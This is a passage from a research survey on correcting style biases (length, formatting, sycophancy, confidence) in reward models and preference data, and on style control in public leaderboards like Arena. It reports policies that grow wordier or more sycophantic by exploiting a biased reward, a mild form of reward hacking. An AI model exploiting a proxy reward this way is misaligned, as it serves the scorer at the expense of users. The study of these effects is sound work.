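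Even a double rewrite doesn't always isolate one property. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer uses ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one lists labelled points. The reward models in the study strongly preferred structured answers, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures, skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the biased version. Its target is the rate at which people choose that version, since people may have good reasons to like a list. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people, and its target is zero.

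A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose people prefer the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs, and the model prefers the longer version in the other 50. Skew is 50% for both, but miscalibration is 100% because the model and people disagree on every pair.

Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. The models preferred the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the jargon version 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, so by this test that preference was not an error. In Soumik's smaller test, however, two people chose Markdown only 57% of the time.

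People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these biases. The published agreement rates imply that, where there was a majority, all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Some of the measured miscalibration on length is therefore probably noise in the human votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at about 57% unanimous, but the paper's authors rated those pairs themselves.

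### Adding pairs in which the biased version loses

To repair the reward models, the researchers searched the models' training data for pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, and the other answer remained the preferred one. The researchers then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias, adding some ordinary Arena examples for the structure and jargon biases.

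Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results differed greatly between biases:

| Bias | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
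| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the reward models' excess preference for vagueness and jargon. The models had no excess preference for structure or sycophancy before training, so training pushed their preference for both below the human rate. A developer who measured skew first would not have corrected for those two.

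The training pairs were also less carefully controlled than the test pairs. GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, and only once, so a reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing along with the bias. The two answers already differed in content before the rewrite. And because the biased answer always lost, the pairs trained the model to penalize lists, when the aim was for it to ignore them. Zhou and colleagues' bias-augmented training of AI judges had the same weakness.

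A more balanced set for a feature such as lists would contain three kinds of pair:

| Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | Wrong, with lists | A wins |
| Correct, with lists | Wrong, plain | A wins |
| Correct, plain | Correct, with lists | Tie |

If there are equal numbers of the first two kinds of pair, lists appear as often in winning answers as in losing ones, and only correctness predicts the label. Training on the tied pairs directly teaches the model that lists add nothing. A developer would leave out the tied pairs for tasks where careful raters find lists useful.

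To train on a tie, the developer averages the Bradley-Terry penalties for the two possible labels. This average is lowest when both answers have the same score. Equal scores give a penalty of 0.69, while a gap of 2 gives 1.13, the average of 0.13 and 2.13.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy. Their repair changed the reward models, and its effect on what an assistant writes is unknown.

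### Changing the content instead of the style

Rewriting answers to add a bias works only for biases the developer already knows about. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit with CROME, a method that changes the content instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of those qualities. The better version is labeled as preferred. To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Since neither answer helps with that question, a difference in style between them should not affect the reward.

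*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) classes CROME among methods that strengthen the right cues rather than weaken the wrong ones. CROME's tied pairs also help weaken the wrong cues, and reward models trained without them were less robust.

A CROME reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for one trained on ordinary pairs. The CROME score fell to 85.2% when a weaker open model did the rewriting. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred the CROME model's pick on 45% of prompts and the ordinary model's pick on 22%, with ties on the rest. The added pairs therefore changed which answers were selected, but the main results cover quality, safety and math, not the length or formatting of the selected answers, so they don't establish that CROME reduced a style bias in selection.

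### Recombining answers across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found a way to add pairs without rewriting anything. RRM, short for robust reward model, borrows answers from other prompts. For each prompt, the method takes the two original answers and adds four more from two randomly chosen prompts. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new, and simple rules supply the labels:

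- If both answers were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one was, it wins. This covers eight of the new pairs.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie. This covers the other six.

Suppose a user asks how to buy a train ticket to Lyon, and one of the borrowed answers is a long, bullet-pointed guide to pruning roses. Even a short, plain answer about tickets is better than that guide.

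The recombination weakens any cue that doesn't depend on the prompt. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the winning and losing sides each contain equal numbers of answers that raters originally preferred and rejected, so long answers, bold text and stock phrases are about equally common on both sides. If the longer answer won 60% of the original pairs, it would win about 51% of all nine pairs that have a winner.

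Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. The researchers therefore checked a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its prediction was clearly off. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

RRM extends the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried. Their version shortened a policy's answers on only one of three datasets, and the policy results for RRM are much stronger. The table shows how an AI judge compared Gemma 2 9B's answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts with GPT-4's answers.

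| Reward model | Use | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM | Best-of-8 | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary | DPO | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | DPO | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM | DPO | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

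The DPO policy trained on RRM's labels wrote answers 29% shorter than the one trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. It also won slightly more often before any adjustment for length, so the improvement doesn't depend on the benchmark's length correction. ODIN, the method with a separate output for length, produced even shorter answers but a lower unadjusted win rate. The published results don't include the length of the starting model's answers, so it's unclear whether RRM shortened answers or only kept them from growing.

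Liu and colleagues also planted an artificial cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They then attached the phrase at random to answers in a best-of-N test. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%. The tied pairs seem to have mattered little, because a policy trained without them wrote answers of the same length and had almost the same win rate.

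RRM can't correct a bias that depends on the prompt. For example, an answer that agrees with a user's false belief about the Great Wall is no longer sycophantic when it is paired with a question about train tickets, so the new pairs contain no evidence about sycophancy. They also don't rule out a reward model that scores relevance first and then favours the longer of two relevant answers, which the original pairs still encourage. The shorter answers suggest that the model didn't learn this length preference to any great extent.

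### Choosing who writes the two answers

The choice of models that write the answers can introduce style cues into a dataset before anyone labels it. Some developers skip judging and instead have a large model and a small model answer each prompt, then always label the large model's answer as preferred, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers, including style, then predicts the label.

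*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October 2026, gives a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label in such a dataset:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers in which each model uses the feature. If the large model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write all of them. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If one model uses more headings in math and the other uses more in coding, the differences may cancel, but a policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

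The researchers kept the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, but replaced the answers. The original answers came from many models, and an AI judge chose between them. Each replacement set came from a single pair of models, and the researchers tested five pairs. When Qwen3 models wrote the answers, the preferred one was longer about 82% of the time. When OLMo 2 models wrote them, it was longer less than half the time, so a model could not learn to pick the preferred answer by choosing the longer one. It could still rely on style, because the formatting-only classifier could separate preferred from rejected math answers even for an OLMo 2 pair.

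Training on the single-pair datasets was also less effective. DPO on the original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while DPO on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. During training, policies learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones much more accurately with single-pair data than with the original data, as would be expected if they were relying on a shortcut.

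The original dataset had an AI judge as well as more writers, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers therefore built another dataset with answers from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to choose the preferred answer.

| Trained model | One pair of writers (average) | Nine writers, no judge | Original data, many writers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
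| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.6 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.8 | +2.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The figures are average changes in points over seven benchmarks. For the first two models, adding writers closed a little over a third of the gap between single-pair data and the original data. For Mistral, it made no difference. The researchers never removed the style cues while keeping the same two writers, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. They also measured only benchmark scores, not whether the policies copied the preferred model's formatting.

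Datasets with human labels involve the same choice. PRISM sampled its answers from many different models, so no single model's habits can correlate with the labels across the whole dataset, but the two answers in a pair may still differ in both quality and house style. Community Alignment prompted one model to write answers that reflect diverse values. Because the answers come from the same model, differences in house style should be smaller, and raters' choices should reveal more about what they value.

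But a prompt for diverse values can add its own patterns to the answers, which may explain the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that Community Alignment's raters rejected. A developer who mainly wants to correct style bias is probably safer using a mixture of writers with an independent judgement of quality. The developer can easily check the result with a style-only classifier. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, the developer can change the mix of writers or add balanced pairs before training.

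### Adding pairs or editing the reward model

All of these methods require retraining the reward model. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with a direct edit to a trained reward model. A typical reward model converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Its last layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score. BiasReducer changes only those weights.

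The method starts by finding a direction in the list of numbers that corresponds to each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It does this using natural differences between answers and, for most attributes, controlled rewrites. Counterfactual rewriting is therefore still part of the work, but it serves to locate a bias instead of training it away. The edit then removes some of the reward head that lies along that direction:

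w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w is the original set of weights, C is the direction for the attribute, and w·C is their dot product. The constant λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the new score has no linear relationship with the attribute on the data used to find the direction. Above 1, the edit penalises the attribute. For each attribute, BiasReducer chooses the strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For a new set of answers, it combines up to four edits, choosing them by how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores.

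The researchers tested three methods on five reward models: further training with RRM pairs, further training with counterfactual pairs for the same kinds of attribute, and the edit. The table shows average accuracy and the gain from each method.

| Test | Original accuracy | RRM pairs | Counterfactual pairs | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | +4.2 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
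| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +4.8 | +4.2 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +4.6 | +3.5 | +6.9 |

The edit had the largest average gain on every test, although RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models. The edit had one advantage, because BiasReducer chose its corrections after examining the test answers (but not their labels), while the methods that added pairs did not have that information.

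Like JudgeBiasBench, the other two tests can't detect overcorrection, because they put the style feature on the side of the wrong or rejected answer. Arena-StyleConflict, for example, has 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had as much formatting or more. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. For one reward model, BiasReducer set the length edit on this test to λ = 1.5, which is past neutrality. The two-point limit on lost accuracy restrains such edits but doesn't rule out overcorrection.

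The researchers then trained two small policies with GRPO, using one of the five reward models before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
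| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original reward model made both policies wordier, and the edit prevented most or all of that growth without lowering rated quality. This effect is clearer than that of the earlier attempt to edit individual neurons in a reward model, which barely changed length or bold text. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. On 100 prompts, Llama gave 11 sycophantic answers against 3, and Qwen gave 8 against 4, which could easily be chance.

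The experiment did not train any policy against a reward model corrected with RRM or counterfactual pairs, so it establishes the edit's advantage over added data only for reward-model accuracy. The GRPO results also leave out unsupported confidence, although the same judge prompt covered it. This omission matters because confidence is the trait that rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

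## Controlling for style on public leaderboards

BiasReducer removes style from a reward model's scores and leaves the preference labels unchanged. Public leaderboards use a similar approach to rank models. On Arena, a user asks two unnamed models a question and votes for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rank. Because voters favour long and formatted answers, a model can rank higher by writing more. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site as Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, which estimates the rankings while statistically holding style features constant.

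### The regression

Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds terms for four style features, which are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. A logistic regression estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

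LMSYS scales each difference in two steps. It first divides the difference by the sum, so for length the feature is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The method then normalizes the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the four weights comparable.

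Length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). In a second analysis in 2025, the weight for length was 0.238. With a weight of 0.24, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival with the same formatting wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.24), or 56% of the time. At two standard deviations, it wins 62% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.25, for example, a 500-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 300-token one.

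Although small in a single vote, that advantage is large compared with the gaps between top-ranked models. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a weight of 0.24 is worth about 42 points. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists a gap of only 22 points between first and tenth place in the ranking of October 22, 2026. Few models write responses that are a full standard deviation longer than their rivals' on average, but even half that difference would be worth about 21 points, almost the whole gap.

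The small weights for formatting measure something different from the 19-point increase in an answer's chance of winning that Movva and colleagues found for headings, lists and bold text at equal length. Each LMSYS weight is for a change of one standard deviation in a single feature, and the regression also accounts for which models wrote the answers. Formatting and length also overlap. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because lists then stood in for length.

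### Which models moved

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
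| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models share a rank when the votes don't show a clear difference between them, so five of these models started in sixth place, and a small change in score can move a model several ranks. Even so, after controlling for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the larger models they had tied with. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

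Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has the larger weight. The effect of each control depends on both the feature's weight and how much the model differs from its rivals on that feature.

LMSYS began the analysis because many users thought GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low. The corrected ranking fits those impressions better, but that is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because LMSYS had no independent measure of quality to compare it with.

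### Adding tone and emojis

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the regression to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each model's side of the conversation into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user wrote.

In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this last result comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer the one that fully complies.

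Tone had much less weight in the regression than those win rates might suggest, at 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the raw advantage of cheerful answers therefore probably came from their length or from the strength of the models that wrote them. The weight for emojis was −0.004, so voters seem to have been indifferent to them once the regression accounted for the other variables.

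After controlling for both style and sentiment, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Length has by far the largest weight, so the older length control may account for much of this change.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised an arena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which the public could not download. The leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head results, changed their policies and added the public version to the leaderboard,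 where it ranked about 32nd.

Findeis and colleagues used *Feedback Forensics* to compare the two versions' answers. The arena version was more verbose, friendlier and more enthusiastic, and used more emojis. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences won votes. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, the extra length would have helped far more than the emojis.

The episode is unusually direct evidence that a developer will shape a model's style to suit arena voters. It also shows why operators can't rely on a statistical correction alone. Style control would have lowered the experimental version's rank, but the score would still have belonged to a model people couldn't use. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the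 one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers can still test several unreleased variants anonymously and choose among them.

### How the board treats style now

Style control began as an optional view and later became the default, probably between April and July 2025. In April, Chen and colleagues still treated the uncorrected ranking as the main one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers changes in method from July 2025, has no entry for the switch. Its August 26 entry records that the web search leaderboard would be "defaulting" to ordinary Bradley-Terry, which implies that other boards already used style control.

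Arena made the exception for search because style affected those votes differently, and it wanted to study the effects first. This fits the earlier finding that voters favour verbosity for songwriting but not for professional emails, and both mean that one set of weights can't be right for every task.

Arena, formerly LMArena, still applied style control to its text rankings by default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference. Arena also publishes uncorrected rankings for text, vision, search and documents, so anyone can see how much the correction affects a given model. It is unclear whether the default also adjusts for tone and emojis.

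In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression so that the estimates of the models' strengths wouldn't include these advantages.

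Arena took a different approach to accuracy in July 2026. Software extracts factual claims from both answers in a sample of comparisons, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a wider gap gives it a larger margin. An optional ranking combines these results with the human votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

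Arena had checked more than two million claims by then, including 1.3 million from text conversations, of which 87% were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. This supports the suspicion from the preference audits that votes reward accuracy only weakly. But the relationship is weak partly because Arena's definition of factuality gives no credit for being informative. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares a detailed answer that is 90% true with a nearly empty one that is 100% true. The second scores higher on factuality, though most people would find the first more useful.

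### Three other leaderboards

| Leaderboard | Who judges | What the ranking adjusts for | Access to the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (text) | Visitors to the site | Length, headings, bold text, lists | Arena publishes a portion |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | An AI judge | Length | No human votes |
| SEAL Showdown | Users of Scale AI's chat app | Length, formatting, loading time | Closed to outsiders |
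| compar:IA | Mostly French-speaking public | No style correction described | Published |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, the benchmark used to test several of the methods in earlier sections, came out a few months before Arena's style control. Its regression is similar but scales length differently:

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function flattens large values, so a gap of three standard deviations counts only about 1.3 times as much as a gap of one. Unlike Arena's formula, it treats a 20-token gap the same whether the answers are short or long.

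Dubois and colleagues, who developed the correction in 2024, tested it by telling the same model to be either concise or verbose. The ordinary win rate ranged from about 23% to 64% depending on the instruction, while the length-controlled rate ranged from about 42% to 52%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the length deliberately. The correction is still incomplete, since the instruction moved the corrected score by about ten points. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for formatting or tone, and its AI judge may reward both.

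Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat app. The app occasionally shows a second model's answer beside the one the user was about to get and asks which is better. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Before any correction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. Controlling for length alone moved it to fourth and left OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first.

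Part of the formatting effect was an accidental result of how the models were connected to the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its API, and users marked it down for this. Controlling for formatting raised it from ninth to fifth, but applying all the controls put it back in ninth.

Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer. The company suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but the slower answers may also have been better. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone. If the reasoning improved the answers, the correction removed real quality along with any bias. Scale AI found that reasoning helped on its harder prompts, but those were uncommon.

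compar:IA is a comparison site run by the French government, which launched it in October 2024 to collect preference data in French. By February 2026 it had more than 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a weekly ranking based on Bradley-Terry models, with no adjustment for style. They acknowledge that voters may favour longer, more confident answers with more emojis, and regard the ranking as exploratory rather than a formal benchmark. Their remedy is to publish the votes so that other researchers can measure the biases and correct for them.

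### Objections to the correction

The most obvious objection to controlling for style is that good presentation is part of a good answer. If a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, a ranking that removes the benefit of lists undervalues the model that wrote it. Arena now largely agrees, writing when it introduced the factuality ranking that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" and that it worried more about polish that hides errors. Publishing rankings with and without the style correction partly answers the objection, since readers who care about presentation can use the uncorrected one, but neither ranking separates useful formatting from decoration.

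A regression also adjusts only for the features it includes. The original version had no term for tone, and neither version has one for unwarranted confidence or for agreeing with a mistaken user. A script can't count these biases, and a model that gains votes through them keeps the benefit. Developers could shift their effort towards features the regression omits, much as confidence rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment when they penalized length. LMSYS points out that the method can include any feature that software can extract, including those an AI model labels. Chen and colleagues later added tone this way, but somebody has to notice a bias before a term for it can be added.

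The most serious problem is that the weights come from correlations. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of that benefit to length and remove it from the scores of models that show their working. The reverse error is also possible, because the regression can estimate the effect of length only from comparisons in which a model writes more or less than usual relative to its opponent. If one model wrote exactly twice as much as every rival on every prompt, you couldn't tell from the votes whether it won on length or substance.

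LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and planned randomized trials, which would answer the question more directly. For example, Arena could show some users a padded version of an answer and others the original, each paired with the same competing answer. The difference in win rates would measure the padding's effect. No such trial of text answers appears to have been published.

### What happens to the votes

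Style control changes how Arena combines votes into a ranking, but not the votes themselves. Suppose a user picks a long answer over a short one that was just as good. The regression attributes part of the preference to length, so the model that wrote the long answer gains less from the win. The stored data still records the long answer as preferred.

*Arena-Rank*, the open-source leaderboard code that LMArena released in December 2025, includes an example that fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to public vote data from July 2025. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick is still in the top ten in that fit, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to score Maverick's style of answer highly, whatever the corrected leaderboard showed.

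Developers can get such data from the roughly 140,000 text conversations that LMArena published in 2025 and described in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, which it says is meant to help improve them. The amount depends on how often a model appears, and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, objected to this. As Willison summarizes it, the critique found that Arena had selected models from Google and OpenAI for far more comparisons than others. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes other figures in the critique, such as the share of open models on the board, which LMArena put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%.

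People do train on votes like these. Movva and colleagues' reward model learned from Arena votes to score unsafe answers above refusals. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators with five million of its own votes, combined with rubrics, which took one open model to second place on its live image leaderboard. The experiment used images rather than text, but it shows that training on arena votes can help a model win more of them. Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested compar:IA's data, and 32% of the 25 who replied used it mainly to train models. The data's licence bars training on answers from proprietary models and some open ones. Scale AI doesn't share its Showdown votes, which limits this kind of reuse but also prevents outsiders from checking the ranking.

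A developer could apply the idea of style control to training by adding a length term to the reward model's formula and dropping it afterwards:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂ + γz))

On a leaderboard, a model's strength is a single number that can't vary with the length of each answer. A reward model, however, reads the answers, so it can learn the preference for length in r and leave γ close to zero. To prevent this, the developer would have to fix γ in advance, perhaps at the leaderboard's estimate, or penalize any correlation between r and length, as ODIN and similar methods do. Using the leaderboard's estimate would also carry over its errors. If some of the 0.24 reflects better content, the reward model will undervalue thorough answers.

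### Whether developers responded

Style control could also affect models indirectly, because a developer that wants a high rank has less reason to train for length once the default ranking stops rewarding it. The incentive is real, as Meta's experimental model showed, but there appears to be no public evidence that a developer made a text model's responses shorter or plainer because of the corrected ranking.

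The closest candidate is OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it fits poorly. OpenAI listed "Fewer emojis" among the changes, as Willison noted at the time. However, the update came out before sentiment control existed, and OpenAI didn't connect the change to any leaderboard. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that removing emojis would barely have affected the model's rank.

The public votes would allow a rough test. A researcher could take models from the same company released before and after style control became the default, give them the same prompts, and compare the length and formatting of their answers. Shorter answers after mid-2025 could be a response to the leaderboard, but they could also be a response to user complaints or the cost of generating text. To help separate these explanations, the researcher could, for example, check whether companies that promote their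 Arena ranks changed more than companies that don't.

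## Testing whether the trained model changed

Unlike a leaderboard adjustment, a correction to preference data should change what a model writes. Many researchers don't check for this change and stop at an earlier test, such as a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs. Lamparth and colleagues explain how a correction can pass that test and still make a model worse.

### Why stored pairs can mislead

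Suppose a developer scores 10,000 stored answers and finds that the reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 words. If the developer then subtracts half a point per 100 words, the link between length and score in those answers must disappear, because the developer calculated the correction from them.

Training then moves the policy away from those answers, towards kinds of answer that were rare or missing in the stored set. Length and score may be related differently in these new answers, so the correction can be too strong or too weak.

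Correcting one trait can also change others that tend to occur with it. A caveat such as "the parish records disagree, but" adds length, so a length penalty can train the policy to drop caveats. Reward models often score answers with caveats lower already. In *One Bias After Another*, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Once extra length no longer raises the reward, a confident tone may decide more of the comparisons, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

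They sort corrections by what happens to the true quality of the policy's answers and to unwanted traits other than the target:

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

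### What the two theorems establish

The impossibility theorem shows that no score or combination of scores calculated from stored answers can always distinguish the first four outcomes in the table. The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the stored answers, reward model, correction and true quality of every answer the same.

The table below adapts the proof's example. The reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. The KL constant β is 1, and the changes are in standard deviations.

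| Starting model's long answers tend to be | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less confident and worse | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| Less confident and slightly better | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
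| Better | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Suppose the starting model's long answers are less confident and slightly better than its short ones. Before the correction, training made answers longer, which held confidence down and raised quality a little. The correction removes the pressure toward length, so confidence rises and quality falls slightly. The stored answers don't show these effects because they come from correlations in the starting model.

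The theorem proves that stored answers can mislead, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under PPO. Stored pairs are therefore reasonable for screening out bad reward models, but they are a poor way to confirm that a model is good.

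Under the sufficiency theorem, a tester can identify the remedy's outcome by measuring true quality and every relevant unwanted trait in the answers of two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure true quality perfectly or list every trait that matters.

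Ranking tests also miss changes in the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but a policy trained with a KL penalty behaves as if the penalty's coefficient β had doubled. Every bias may then look smaller because training was weaker. GRPO is less affected because it divides scores by their standard deviation.

### The length-penalty experiment

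In their GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

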